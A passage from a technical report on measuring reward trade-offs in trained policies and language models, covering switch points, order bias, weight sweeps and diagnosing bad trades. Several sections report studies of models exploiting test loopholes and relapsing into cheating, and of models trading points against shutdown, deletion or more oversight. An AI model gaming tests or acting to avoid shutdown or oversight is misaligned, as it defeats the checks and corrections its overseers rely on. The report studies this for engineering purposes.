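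If a policy takes every trade at a loss of 5 percent and none at 10 percent, the switch point could be anywhere between the two, and the fitted slope grows without limit. Wang and colleagues dealt with this common fitting problem by adding a few made-up, evenly split results at the shortest and longest lengths, which kept the slope finite. For a trade-off test, running new trials at 6, 7, 8 and 9 percent would be more informative.

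Asking the model to name its switch point cannot replace running the trials. In an exchange in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025), a model named the question at which it would switch from one reward to another. When pressed, it said that it had simulated a typical human pattern.

### Rewording, reordering and changing the stakes

Language models often favour whichever option comes first, or whichever comes second. The engineer should therefore show the trade first in half the trials and add a term to the fit,

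a + b × loss + c × s,

where s is 1 if the trade comes first and −1 if it comes second. The switch points for the two orders are then −(a + c)/b and −(a − c)/b.

Wang and colleagues treat a position bias as strong if it gives the option in one position at least a 76 percent chance of being chosen over an otherwise equal option, which corresponds to a c of about 1.15. With that c and the a and b from the example, the policy would switch at 14.2 percent when the trade comes first and at 6.6 percent when it comes second. If L were 12, the policy would look acceptable in one order but not in the other. Pooling the two orders without the extra term would also make the curve look flatter than it is in either order.

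Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, argue that order effects are how models express indifference when they have to choose. When GPT-4o chose between $3,000 and a car, it picked option A in both orders. It consistently chose the money when the amount was $10,000 and the car when it was $1,000. Averaging over both orders also made choices across many models easier to predict. This is good evidence that the average locates the switch point. But a deployed agent sees its options in one order at a time, so a strong position bias can still make it give up a lot for a small gain. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026), which infers what models would pay for features of a hotel room, found some order bias in every model.

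To test how much wording matters, the engineer writes several versions of the question and fits a switch point to each. The existing evidence is mixed. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) tested OpenAI models on moral dilemmas in four wordings, with 100 trials for each combination, and found wording effects of 69 to 100 percentage points. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) found much less variation across five wordings. The standard deviation was 9.3 percent of the average for a questionnaire about values and 2.5 percent for decisions in concrete scenarios, which suggests that concrete choices are safer to use.

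Mazeika and colleagues report that a model's results correlate highly across seven languages, different option labels and other format changes. But a high correlation is not enough for a trade-off test. If a new wording doubled every switch point, the correlation would still be perfect, but a policy that stayed within its limit under the old wording could exceed it under the new one.

A model's answers can also depend on the form of the question. Suppose a model values one item at $30 more than another. It should then judge the first item at $50 and the second at $20 to be equally good offers. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) tests whether judgments of items agree with judgments of priced offers in this way, and finds that they do not.

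The last check is to change the size of the gain or the baselines. If the policy has an exchange rate of 10.4, raising the gain from 1 to 2 percent should move the switch point to a loss of about 20.8 percent. If the switch point stays near 10, the policy is reacting only to the size of the loss, and 10.4 is not an exchange rate. The engineer can also multiply both baselines by ten and keep the percentages the same. People may have good reasons to want a different rate at a larger scale, but the engineer should know if the policy has one.

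### Points against penalties

Keeling, Street and colleagues (2024) used this design in an early study, *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* They wanted to know whether language models might be sentient, but the method works with any penalty. A model picks 1, 2 or 3 and earns that many points, but the prompt says that picking 3 also brings a momentary pain, rated from 1 to 10. They ran each rating 50 times on each of nine models. Without a penalty, every model picked 3 in all 50 runs.

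Six of the nine models became significantly less likely to pick 3 as the pain rating rose, but the slopes ranged from −2.79 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to −0.11 for Llama 3.1 8B. At those slopes, the chance of picking 3 would fall from 90 to 10 percent over 1.6 points on the pain scale for Claude and over 40 points for Llama, but the scale ends at 10. A significant slope therefore doesn't guarantee a meaningful switch point. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Command R+ clearly switched.

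The results also depended on how the prompt described the pain. When Keeling and colleagues used eight phrases, from "extremely mild" to "excruciating", GPT-4o no longer switched clearly, and Command R+ returned to picking 3 when the pain was excruciating. Claude 3 Opus refused to play in 78 percent of runs with "extremely intense" pain. Keeling and colleagues counted refusals together with choices of 1 or 2. A test for steep trades should count refusals separately, because a model that refuses to play has not rejected the trade.

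In *Beyond Mimicry*, Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) replaced pain with outcomes closer to a model's circumstances, such as less computing power, more human oversight, shutdown or deletion. In a sixth scenario, picking 2 earned the model free time. They ran each of eight models 550 times per scenario, with 50 runs at each rating from 0 to 10. Of the 48 combinations of model and scenario, 23 had a significant slope and 15 had a switch point within the scale. Mikaelson and colleagues judged only 5 coherent and found no trade-off in 26.

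Some of the switch points need careful interpretation. GPT-5's switch point of 15.97 for restrictions on its abilities is extrapolated from a scale that stops at 10. For deletion, the switch points of 0.50 for Claude 4.1 Opus and 4.50 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 are midpoints between the last rating at which the model always picked 3 and the first at which it never did.

The count of 5 is probably too low, because a combination could reach the top two classes only if its choices changed in the same direction at every step. GPT-4o failed this requirement in one scenario even though its choices moved by 90 percentage points. With 50 runs per rating, two neighbouring ratings with true rates of 95 and 93 percent will come out in the wrong order about a quarter of the time. Such noise can't explain the many combinations in which the choices hardly changed. But a model that picks 3 at every rating may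 switch only at a rating beyond the end of the scale.

### Exchange rates inferred from pairwise choices

Mazeika and colleagues inferred exchange rates without building a graded series for each pair. They asked models which of two outcomes they preferred, where an outcome might be a number of lives saved in some country. They put most prompts to a model ten times and used both orders. From the answers they estimated a utility for each outcome, a number that is higher the more often the model chooses it. They then fitted a curve to each type of outcome X,

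utility of N units of X = a_X × ln N + b_X.

Two quantities are equivalent if their utilities are equal. If X and Y have the same slope a and intercepts b_X and b_Y, then one unit of X is worth exp((b_X − b_Y)/a) units of Y. This method implies that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life.

The exponential makes these exchange rates sensitive to small changes in the utilities, which run from about −3 to 3. If a is 0.2, for example, a change of wording that raises b_X by only 0.46 multiplies the exchange rate by ten, but may hardly change the ranking of outcomes. Two wordings can therefore correlate highly and still give very different exchange rates.

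The prompt is also ambiguous, because the model has to choose which "implied state of the world" it would prefer without being told that choosing one group means the other dies. A model could treat the options as two pieces of news instead of a trade. The warehouse plans avoid this problem because each option includes both metrics.

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) criticise the use of forced choices in *Randomness, Not Representation*. When GPT-4o could give a neutral answer, it consistently valued lives equally. Mazeika and colleagues had anticipated part of this, noting that a model may deny a preference when asked directly even though its choices show a preference overall. A model may use a neutral option to give the socially acceptable answer, but forcing a choice may turn a very slight preference into a ratio of ten to one. An engineer can run the test both ways, as *Mind the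 Gap* (2026) does by adding "equal" and "depends" to the two options. If the deployed system has to pick a plan, however, the forced version is closer to its actual task.

### Whether the choices predict conduct

The main objection to this approach is that a model's answers in a test may not match its behavior in real tasks. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, provide some of the strongest evidence for this. They used pairwise choices to estimate each of seven models' utilities, which correctly predicted 94 percent of further choices. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations, and promised that the winning entry would bring about an outcome the model had ranked either high or low. Across 8,400 pairs, judges preferred the entry with the high-ranked outcome 51.2 percent of the time, which is indistinguishable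 from chance. The models could write better, since entries written after a direct appeal for effort won 76.8 percent of comparisons.

This is strong evidence against treating the choices as motives. It is weaker evidence against a graded choice test, because a scheduling agent only has to pick the plan it favours, not work harder for it.

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) addresses the question more directly, because it uses preferences fitted to models' answers to predict their choices in the final round of games, where planning ahead no longer matters. The predictions were most consistently inaccurate for the model's own payoff. The consequences for the partner's payoff and the environment varied with the game and the model.

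In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) found that four models made fairly orderly decisions about medical cases. They asked each model for the probability that a patient was ill and, separately, whether to diagnose illness, rule it out or defer. The probability is the graded variable. If a missed illness is R times as bad as a false alarm, diagnosing illness is better than ruling it out whenever the probability exceeds 1/(1 + R), so a switch from ruling out to diagnosing at 20 percent implies that R is 4.

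The ratios inferred from the models' decisions accounted for 61 to 82 percent of those decisions, depending on the model, while the ratios the models reported accounted for only 24 to 60 percent. Part of that gap arises because Yamin and colleagues fitted the inferred ratios to the same decisions. The inferred ratios also changed substantially when the prompt stated the probability, even when that probability was the model's own estimate. An engineer should therefore run a graded test with the same prompt and information that the system will have in use.

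Wang and colleagues found that when models chose which questions to answer, more capable ones made fewer circular choices, such as preferring X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. The trend held up fairly well when they excluded models with a strong position bias. For workplace tasks, the trend was weak and statistically insignificant, so greater capability may not make graded tests reliable on the kind of work an agent does.

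The best safeguard is to compare the switch point with the trade the policy has already made. Policy B, from the earlier examples, gave up 10 percent of metric 2 for 1 percent of metric 1, so a switch point of 10.4 is consistent with that trade. If the test had given a switch point of 3, the engineer should have trusted the measured loss and looked for what the test left out. A high switch point is harder to interpret when the policy has so far lost nothing, because it may be an artefact of the questions, or the policy may not yet have had the chance to make the trade.

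## Varying the weights to find sudden changes

A measured trade and a switch point both describe one policy, trained with one set of weights. Slightly different weights may produce a policy that trades very differently, and the only dependable way to find out is to train more policies. In a weight sweep, an engineer trains a series of policies that differ only in the weights of the composite reward:

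1. Choose the pairs of objectives to test.
2. Choose a range of weights for each pair.
3. Train several policies at each weight, using different random seeds.
4. Plot every metric against the weight, with one point per policy.
5. Add new weights where neighbouring results differ most, and repeat.

### Choosing the pairs

A reward with 34 components has 561 pairs, far too many to sweep, so the engineer starts with those whose implied exchange rate is near or above the trade-off limit. For each pair, the engineer varies the ratio of the two weights and keeps the other weights fixed. The engineer plots all the metrics, because the loss may appear on a third metric.

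In *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, Tsoi and Dönmez (2026) tested two ways to predict, with little compute, which objectives will conflict. They trained 7-billion-parameter language models on pairs of answers scored for several qualities. Each model had two objectives, helpfulness and one other, balanced by a weight between 0 and 1.

The conflict rate is the share of answer pairs in the training data for which the two objectives prefer different answers. The score correlation shows whether answers that do well on one objective also do well on the other. It is computed from the model's answers to 400 prompts before training, which a reward model scores on both objectives. Tsoi and Dönmez then checked which weights led to improvement on both objectives after training.

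| Data and second objective | Score correlation | Conflict rate | Weights at which both objectives improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer: correctness | 0.98 | 0.03 | All |
| HelpSteer: coherence | 0.91 | 0.07 | All |
| HelpSteer: complexity | 0.10 | 0.20 | Two of five |
| HelpSteer: longer answers | −0.16 | 0.23 | Only 0.9 |
| HelpSteer: shorter answers | 0.16 | 0.77 | None |
| UltraFeedback: honesty | 0.85 | 0.18 | None |
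| UltraFeedback: instruction-following | 0.88 | 0.16 | None |
| UltraFeedback: truthfulness | 0.81 | 0.19 | None |

The predictions were good for HelpSteer, which human annotators scored, but failed for UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 scored. The high correlations in UltraFeedback suggested that both objectives would improve, but the second got worse at every weight.

Repetition seems to be a large part of the reason. The UltraFeedback models had started writing answers of up to about 970 words, nearly all of which repeated some four-word sequence. When Tsoi and Dönmez regenerated the answers with repetition blocked, the length fell by more than half and both scores rose by 0.10 to 0.15, which fits the predictions much better. But the same reward model scored both sets of answers, so it may simply give repetitive answers lower scores.

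Each setting was trained only once, so it is unclear how much of the table would change with a different seed. The conflict rate also counts disagreements without measuring their size, so two objectives that disagree on 3 percent of answers could still produce a severe loss on those answers. The measurements are useful for deciding which pairs to sweep first, but a good result isn't a reason to skip an important pair.

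### Spacing the weights

Evenly spaced weights waste many runs in ranges where little changes, as Das and Dennis explained. Multiplying the implied exchange rate by a constant factor each time works better. With a weight of w on metric 1 and 1 − w on metric 2, rates of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 correspond to weights of 0.50, 0.67, 0.80, 0.89, 0.94 and 0.97. The range should include rates on both sides of the trade-off limit.

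A coarse sweep of the weights can show that a policy's behavior changes without showing how. *Autonomous Aerial Manipulation via Contextual Contrastive Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a flying robot that was trained on a hooking task and penalized for abrupt changes of action. The researchers tried penalty weights of 0.02, 0.2 and 2, and sensibly compared only the task rewards, because changing a penalty's weight also changes its contribution to the total reward. When the penalty applied only to changes above a threshold, the policy completed the task at all three weights. Without the threshold, it succeeded only at 0.02, and the sweep doesn't show where between 0.02 and 0.2 it began to fail, or whether it did so suddenly or gradually.

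The next weight to try is about 0.063, which splits that tenfold range into two equal ratios. The engineer then keeps splitting whichever half contains the larger change. After four rounds, the ends of the range differ by about 15 percent, and the search has used four new weights instead of the fifteen that an even grid would need. If the metric still falls by the full amount across this narrow range, it either jumps or changes so fast that the difference doesn't matter in practice. If each split roughly halves the fall, the change is gradual.

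Before interpreting a fall, the engineer should score every policy in the sweep with every set of weights. This takes no further training, since the metrics are already on record. If the policy trained at a given weight doesn't have the highest score at that weight, training has missed a better policy. This check would be useful for the flying robot without the threshold. If the successful policy trained at 0.02 outscores the failed one under the 0.2 reward, the heavier penalty made the task harder to learn. Otherwise, it made the task not worth doing.

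*Combining Automated Optimisation of Hyperparameters and Reward Shape* (2024) found that the best reward weights depend on training settings (hyperparameters) such as the learning rate, strongly for one weight and less so for others. An engineer who finds a jump should therefore repeat the nearby runs with a different learning rate to see whether the jump moves.

Six initial weights and four extra ones, with five seeds each, require 50 training runs for a single pair. Tsoi and Dönmez tried to fill the gaps between trained models without more training, either by using the model with the nearest weight or by blending the parameters of the two models on either side. Blending came closer to a directly trained model overall, but was far off on helpfulness at a weight of 0.9. Neither method suits a search for jumps, because using the nearest model turns any curve into steps and blending may make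 a real jump look gradual.

### Jumps and random seeds

Suppose one run at w = 0.90 ends with metric 2 at 100, and one run at w = 0.92 ends with it at 90. Either the weight or the seed may have caused the difference. With five runs at each weight, the engineer can usually tell which. If all five runs at 0.90 end near 100 and all five at 0.92 end near 90, the weight caused it. If the results at both weights scatter between 90 and 100, the original two runs were very little evidence that the weight matters. The results may also form two groups at both weights, one near 100 and one near 90. In that case the policy does switch, but the seed affects the weight at which it switches.

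Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found this two-group pattern in small language models. They randomly reset the last layers of a half-billion-parameter model, then trained it on news mixed with multiple-choice exam questions, repeating this 80 times for each proportion of questions. With 5 percent exam questions, most runs scored near zero on the exam because the models didn't answer in the required format. With 10 percent, one group of runs still scored near zero, while another scored at least 25 percent, the level of random guessing. With more than 20 percent, every run scored around 25 percent or higher.

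Training one model per mixture would have shown a sudden jump, but the mixture where it appeared would have depended on chance. In a separate experiment on addition, with hundreds of seeds, Zhao and colleagues found that the share of successful runs rose gradually with model size, even where the most common result jumped. A weight sweep should therefore report the share of runs that switch at each weight, not just the weight at which one series of runs switched.

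Zhao and colleagues formally checked for separate groups using Hartigan's dip test, which measures how far a set of results is from the closest single-peaked distribution. The test clearly detected two groups among their 80 runs. They still found both groups when they replaced accuracy with a continuous measure of error, so the pass-or-fail scoring had not created them. With only five or ten runs, the dip test will rarely detect anything, and a plot of the individual results is more useful.

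Small samples can easily miss a split. If half of all runs at some weight switch, three runs will agree with each other a quarter of the time. If one run in five switches, five runs will contain no switch about a third of the time. The risk is greatest close to a threshold. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) describes training in which a model assesses its own answers. With too many problems, the model collapses into giving the same answer to all of them. Near the critical number of problems, some runs collapsed and others with identical settings didn't. The chance of collapse rose from 0 to 1 as the number of problems grew by a factor of a few.

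### Computing the weights where the best policy changes

The optimistic linear support algorithm chooses which weights to train at. It starts with the extreme weights, then repeatedly trains at a corner weight, where two of the policies found so far tie for the best score. Training there is a good way to find a better policy between those two, if one exists. Mossalam, Assael and colleagues (2016) combined the algorithm with neural networks in *Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

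The policies in the earlier example were A (100, 100), C′ (100.6, 97) and B (101, 90). With weight w on metric 1 and 1 − w on metric 2, A scores 100, C′ scores 97 + 3.6w and B scores 90 + 11w.

| Run | Weight on metric 1 | Best known score before the run | Highest possible score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | None | Unknown | Finds A |
| 2 | 1 | 100 | Unknown | Finds B |
| 3 | 0.909 | 100 | 100.91 | Finds C′, which scores 100.27 |
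| 4 | 0.833 | 100 | 100.25 | Finds nothing better |
| 5 | 0.946 | 100.41 | 100.57 | Finds nothing better |

After the first two runs, the search has found only A and B, which both score 100 at w = 0.909. The best achievable score at each weight is the highest of several straight lines, so its graph is convex and can't rise above a straight line joining the known best scores at two weights. The line from 100 at w = 0 to 101 at w = 1 reaches 100.91 at w = 0.909, so a new policy could add at most 0.91 points there.

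The third run finds C′, which creates two new corner weights. A and C′ tie at w = 0.833, where 100 = 97 + 3.6w, and C′ and B tie at w = 0.946, where 97 + 3.6w = 90 + 11w. The search tries 0.833 first, then 0.946, because the possible improvement is 0.25 points at 0.833 and 0.16 at 0.946. Neither run finds a better policy, and no corner weights remain.

The implied exchange rates at these two corner weights are 5 and 17.5, which match the observed rates of the moves from A to C′ and from C′ to B. The engineer now knows that the move to B exceeds the trade-off limit of 12, and at which weight B starts to score higher than C′.

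If C (100.4, 95.5) replaced C′, the third run would find nothing new, because C scores only 99.95 at w = 0.909. The search would end with a single switch from A to B, which is correct for this purpose because no weighted sum would select C.

To save time, the algorithm skips corner weights where the possible improvement is below a chosen threshold. A threshold of 1 point would end the search after two runs and miss C′. The engineer would then expect metric 2 to drop by 10 units at once instead of by 3 and then by 7. The threshold has to be low because, near a switch, large differences in the metrics change the score only slightly.

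If the numbers of states and actions are finite, there are only finitely many corner weights, so the search must end, as *Sample-Efficient Multi-Objective Learning via Generalized Policy Improvement Prioritization* (2023) proves for a related algorithm. Researchers have used the neural-network version on larger problems, including power grid control in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (2025). But the calculation assumes that every run finds the best policy. If the third run returned A instead of C′, a shortfall of only 0.27 points, the search would stop with the wrong answer. Mossalam and colleagues acknowledge that deep reinforcement learning is not guaranteed to find the best policy, and they treat the possible improvement as a rough guide. Running several seeds at each corner weight would reduce the risk.

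Mossalam and colleagues also reduced computation by starting each run from the network trained at the nearest weight. Resetting the last layer worked better than keeping the whole network. This shortcut can misplace a jump, because a run that starts from A may stay at A well past the switch. Sweeping once with rising weights and once with falling weights would reveal this, since the switch would appear at different weights in the two sweeps.

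### Knees and fast-changing stretches

A search can also start from the knees of the Pareto front, where a small gain on one metric brings a large loss on the other. Knees have no agreed numerical definition, according to Giovannelli and colleagues, and existing methods can select different points. One method selects the point farthest from the line between the two ends of the front. Here that would be C′, which lies 3 units of metric 2 above the line from A to B. Another selects the policy that is best for the most weights. With evenly spread weights, that would be A, which is best for every w up to 0.833, even though A is one end of the front.

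Giovannelli and colleagues instead calculate how fast the outcomes change as the weights change. They define a knee as a point where the worst local trade-off is as mild as possible. They also use these derivatives to find "most-changing sub-fronts", the stretches around a point where outcomes respond most strongly to the weights.

The smooth front from the earlier discussion of Das and Dennis, where gaining t units of metric 1 costs 10t² units of metric 2, shows why this is useful. The best t is w/(20(1 − w)), so metric 2 falls at a rate of

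w / (20(1 − w)³)

per unit of weight. At w = 0.5, raising the weight by 0.01 costs about 0.002 units of metric 2. At w = 0.9 it costs about 0.5, so a sweep needs much closer spacing there.

Fast changes in the best policy tend to occur away from knees. At a sharp knee, one policy stays the best over a wide range of weights, as C′ does from 0.833 to 0.946, so a weight well inside that range is a fairly safe choice. On a nearly straight stretch, the slope hardly changes, so a small change in weight can move the best policy from one end to the other.

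The method needs first and second derivatives, or approximations to them, and a metric has no derivative where it jumps. For trained policies, an engineer can divide the change in a metric by the change in weight between neighbouring runs, but this magnifies the noise. If metric 2 has a standard deviation of 1 unit across seeds, five runs at a weight of 0.90 and five at 0.92 give a rate of change with a standard error of about 32 units per unit of weight, while the true rate on the smooth front is about 64. The estimate is good enough to choose the next weight, but not to compare two stretches of the front precisely.

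### Policies that score alike and behave differently

A plot of the metrics can't show a change that no metric measures, such as the submarine turning left instead of right. Mone and colleagues look for such changes by comparing how much policies differ in their scores with how much they differ in their behaviour.

Mone and colleagues record 50 runs of each policy on the front. A neural network called an encoder compresses each run's sequence of states and actions into three numbers, without seeing the rewards. Averaging these over the 50 runs gives each policy a position in a "behaviour space". They then plot each pair of neighbouring policies along the front, with distance in the objectives on the horizontal axis and distance in behaviour on the vertical axis. A pair in the upper left has almost the same scores but behaves very differently. A pair in the lower right has different scores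 but similar behaviour, which often means the front has a gap.

They summarise the whole front with a measure called trustworthiness,

T = 1 − 2/(N·k·(2N − 3k − 1)) × (sum of rank − k),

where N is the number of policies and k is the number of neighbours considered, here 2. The sum covers each policy's two nearest neighbours in behaviour, leaving out any that are also among its two nearest on the front. The rank is a neighbour's position when the other policies are in order of their distance on the front. With ten policies, for example, a close behavioural neighbour that ranks ninth on the front lowers T by about 0.05. A related measure, continuity, swaps the roles of behaviour and front.

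Mone and colleagues tested this on two grid worlds. Trustworthiness was about 0.51 and continuity 0.47 in the world with treasure on both sides, compared with 0.99 and 1.00 in the world where the treasures follow a smooth curve. A simple hand-designed description of behaviour, which counted moves left, right and down, gave similar results, so the encoder had captured the relevant difference. In the two-sided world, a pair of neighbours that head in opposite directions also stood out in the plot.

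They then applied the method to two simulated robots. Trustworthiness was 0.991 for 80 policies of a running robot, HalfCheetah, and 0.945 for 160 policies of a one-legged robot, MO-Hopper. These high figures describe the front as a whole, and the plot for MO-Hopper still contained pairs with similar scores and very different behaviour, including policies 50 and 51. On video, policy 50 lunges forward with large, forceful actions, while policy 51 stays more upright and moves more smoothly. Policy 83 makes aggressive jumps and often loses its balance, whereas policy 84 moves cautiously to keep it, a difference that would matter on a real robot. The three objectives are forward progress, jump height and control cost, none of which counts falls directly.

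The method doesn't show whether a difference matters or whether the reward omits something. Mone and colleagues leave those judgments to people who know what the system is for. Someone who cares about falls can add falls per run to the metrics and include it in the next sweep.

These experiments also cannot separate the effect of the weights from the effect of chance. All the policies for each robot came from a single training run of the multi-objective algorithm, and the five seeds that Mone and colleagues report apply only to the encoder. Retraining with policy 50's weights might produce policy 51's gait. The encoder also adds some variation. In the smooth grid world, where all neighbouring policies should be equally far apart, it gave distances from 0.2 to 0.55. Viewers could hardly see any difference between the two HalfCheetah policies that Mone and colleagues selected. An engineer should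 watch the videos and retrain both policies before concluding that the weights caused a change.

### Xu's retraining experiments

Full sweeps are rare for large language models because each run is expensive. Xu reports one of the larger attempts to test how a small change in the reward affects the result. Xu trained a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model that handles images and text on three classes of prompts (safety, human values and general tasks), with a separate reward model for each class.

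Xu compared two models with a reference, Model-1. For Model-2, Xu slightly modified the safety reward model and left the other two reward models, the data and the mixture of prompts unchanged. For Model-3, Xu kept Model-1's reward models but removed about 200 prompts that annotators had found hard to classify as unsafe or normal. Both models scored very differently from Model-1 on safety and human-values benchmarks outside the training data. Xu concludes that small changes to the rewards or the data can shift the policy substantially.

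The experiments don't establish this, because Xu reports only one model per condition, without repeated seeds or error bars. He notes that training noise commonly makes results vary between runs. If benchmark scores have a standard deviation of 3 points across identical runs, two single runs will differ by more than 8 points about one time in twenty. With ten independent benchmarks, the chance of at least one such difference is about 40 percent. Xu says that two training frameworks gave comparable final performance, which suggests that the variation may be modest, but he gives no figures for it.

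Even if the differences are real, they may not be jumps. Xu doesn't say how much the modified safety model's scores differed from the original's. His theorem limits the largest change in any reward, but a modification that looks slight could change some answers' scores a great deal. Similarly, removing 200 ambiguous prompts could matter because they may have been the main source of information about where to draw the line between refusing and helping.

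Training Model-1 three or four more times would show how much the results vary by chance. To look for a jump, Xu could also blend the two safety reward models,

(1 − s) × original score + s × modified score,

and train at several values of s between 0 and 1. This turns a one-off comparison into a sweep. Until someone does this, the experiments are a good reason to suspect that large models are sensitive to small changes in the reward, but they can't show how often such changes cause a switch.

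### Longer training and more capable models

A policy can also switch behaviour while the reward weights stay the same, because it has trained for longer or because the model is more capable. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) is an early study of this. They trained policies on nine deliberately faulty rewards in four simulated tasks (traffic, pandemic restrictions, blood glucose and an Atari game). They varied network size by factors of 100 to 10,000, and in some tasks also varied the number of training steps, the precision of the actions or the quality of the observations. In five of the nine cases, the true reward fell as the faulty one rose. In four of those five, the behaviour changed abruptly at a certain network size.

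In one traffic task, the faulty reward measured average speed instead of commuting time. Smaller networks let a car merge onto the highway, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger networks stopped the car on the ramp. Average speed went up because most cars were already on the highway, but average commuting time got much worse because the car on the ramp never merged.

Four of the nine rewards had the right components but the wrong weights, which is the fault closest to this report's subject. The true reward fell as the networks grew for only one of these four. In the Atari game, where the reward gave too little weight to smooth movement, larger networks did not lower the true reward, but with longer training it rose at first and then fell. Both network size and training time are therefore worth varying.

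Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies automatically by measuring how much their actions differed from a trusted policy's. Every detector they report did worse than chance, or only slightly better, on at least one task. The best detector on the pandemic task ranked a bad policy as more suspect than an acceptable one 88 percent of the time, but only 57 percent of the time on one of the traffic tasks. A policy may act differently because it is better, so a difference in actions alone is weak evidence of harm.

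Researchers have more recently found similar reversals in language models. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) rewarded a 14-billion-parameter model for passing an incomplete set of programming tests with three known loopholes. Its pass rate on those tests climbed to 0.86. On the full tests, its pass rate peaked at 0.49 near step 100 and then fell to 0.12, so a run stopped at step 100 would not have shown the decline.

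At each checkpoint, Beigi and colleagues asked the model whether a given solution was correct, whether the tests would accept it and how the tests could be fooled. The quality of its answers predicted later cheating even while the model still rarely cheated. An engineer could ask such questions during a sweep to decide which runs to extend.

A long period without change is not evidence that training has settled. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) describes agents that passed through several plateaus in a small grid world, with abrupt changes between them, even though the task stayed the same.

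The timing of the switch may depend on how much reward the policy earns from honest work. In *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), models returned to cheating after a period of solving problems legitimately. The relapse came earlier when researchers limited how many correct solutions could contribute to each training update. With easier problems, one model never relapsed, but another that solved fewer of them still did. Task difficulty is therefore also worth varying, especially if the system will face harder problems in use.

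Greater capability does not always make the problem worse. *SpecBench* (2026) compared coding agents' scores on tests they could see and tests they couldn't, and found that the gap was smaller for stronger models, though never zero. Stronger models may be better at finding loopholes but may also have less need for them. This result doesn't contradict that of Pan and colleagues, who trained each network on a faulty reward, whereas *SpecBench* compares existing models on the same tasks.

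A sweep on a small model can therefore be wrong in either direction, but it uses little compute and is still a useful way to find the pairs and weights that deserve attention. The engineer can then use the few feasible runs of the full-size model to test the intended weights and weights slightly to either side, training each run for at least as long as the final system.

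## Finding the cause of a bad trade

A steep trade can come from the weights or units in the reward function, a reward component that is a poor proxy for its metric, a fault in the training, or a real conflict between the metrics. Each cause needs a different fix. For example, lowering a weight will probably not help if the fault is in the training algorithm.

### One test for each cause

The tests compare the new policy with the baseline on the same tasks. The engineer needs every metric, every component, and the composite reward calculated with the weights in the reward function.

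| Result | Likely cause | What to inspect |
|---|---|---|
| The composite reward rose | The reward function | Weights, units and missing metrics |
| A component rose while the metric it stands for fell | A poor proxy | Cases that score well on the component and badly on the metric |
| The composite reward fell or stayed level | The training | Normalisation, learning rate, seeds and length of the run |
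| Retraining with the lost metric held at its old level forfeits the gain | The task itself | The trade-off limit |

Several rows can apply at once, so it is worth running all four tests even if the first gives a clear result.

With a weight of 0.92 on metric 1, moving from policy A (100, 100) to policy B (101, 90) raises the composite reward by 0.12, so the weights are enough to explain the trade. With a weight of 0.60, the same move lowers the composite reward from 100 to 96.6, so something else must have caused it.

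The first row also covers metrics that the reward leaves out. In *BalCapRL*, Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to describe images. Their reward had three equally weighted components: the share of a caption's statements that are correct, how much of a reference caption it covers, and how clear and fluent it is. Training raised the model's score on CaptionQA, which tests how useful a caption is for answering questions about the image, from 70.0 to 75.0. Without the fluency component, the reward did not penalize clumsy writing. Training with that reward brought the CaptionQA score to 76.3, but the model's result in CapArena, which compares captions head to head, fell from −12.0 to −51.0, and the captions nearly doubled in length.

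The same study has an example of a poor proxy. The correctness component counted only statements about things one could point to in the image. When Ye and colleagues dropped that rule, the model filled its captions with remarks about serenity, harmony and the beauty of nature. Such remarks are hard to call false, but they don't tell a reader what the image contains. The CaptionQA score fell to 63.5, below its level before training. An engineer can find this kind of fault by comparing the component with an outside measure and reading the captions on which the two disagree most.

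If the composite reward fell, the order of events can help identify the cause. In several of Verma's failed runs with a search agent, the number of search turns per question rose sharply about fifteen steps before the reward dropped. Such erratic behaviour suggests that training is breaking down, not that the policy has found a trade that raises the reward. Verma treats 1.5 times the usual number of turns as a warning, but he calibrated this threshold only on his own runs.

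For the last test, the engineer retrains with a heavy penalty whenever metric 2 drops below 100. If metric 1 still reaches 101, the loss on metric 2 was unnecessary, but if metric 1 stays at 100, the gain probably depends on that loss. The penalty may instead have made it harder to find a policy that reaches 101 without the loss, so the engineer should use several seeds and start some runs from policy B. Whether the trade is acceptable still depends on the trade-off limit, even if the two metrics do conflict.

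### What each component contributes to a decision

Totals over a whole run can't show which component is behind a particular choice. Value decomposition can, for algorithms that learn a Q-function, which here estimates the future reward from taking an action and then following the current policy. The engineer has the network learn a separate estimate for each component. Because the reward is a weighted sum, so is the Q-value:

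Q = w1·Q1 + w2·Q2 + … + wK·QK

Training can therefore use the sum as before. In the example with a weight of 0.92, B's composite Q-value is only 0.12 above A's, but the separate estimates show that B loses 10 units on metric 2.

*Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues, 2022) added a separate value estimate for each part of the reward to soft actor-critic, a common algorithm for controlling robots. Learning many estimates is harder than learning one, and the first version performed worse than the original algorithm. After two changes to the training, it matched or slightly beat the original overall on eight simulated tasks.

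They also introduced a measure called influence. It compares the direction in which the Q-function pushes the action with the direction after removing component i:

influence of i = ‖slope of Q − slope of Q without i‖ = wi × ‖slope of Qi‖

A metric's influence on an action depends on its weighted slope, which is how fast its weighted expected reward changes as the action changes. Suppose a driving policy expects 50 points from a lane bonus however hard it accelerates. The bonus has a slope of zero, so it has no influence on acceleration, even though it may make up most of the reward. If the weighted slopes for speed and comfort are 3 and 1, speed has 3/(3 + 1), or 75 percent, of the influence.

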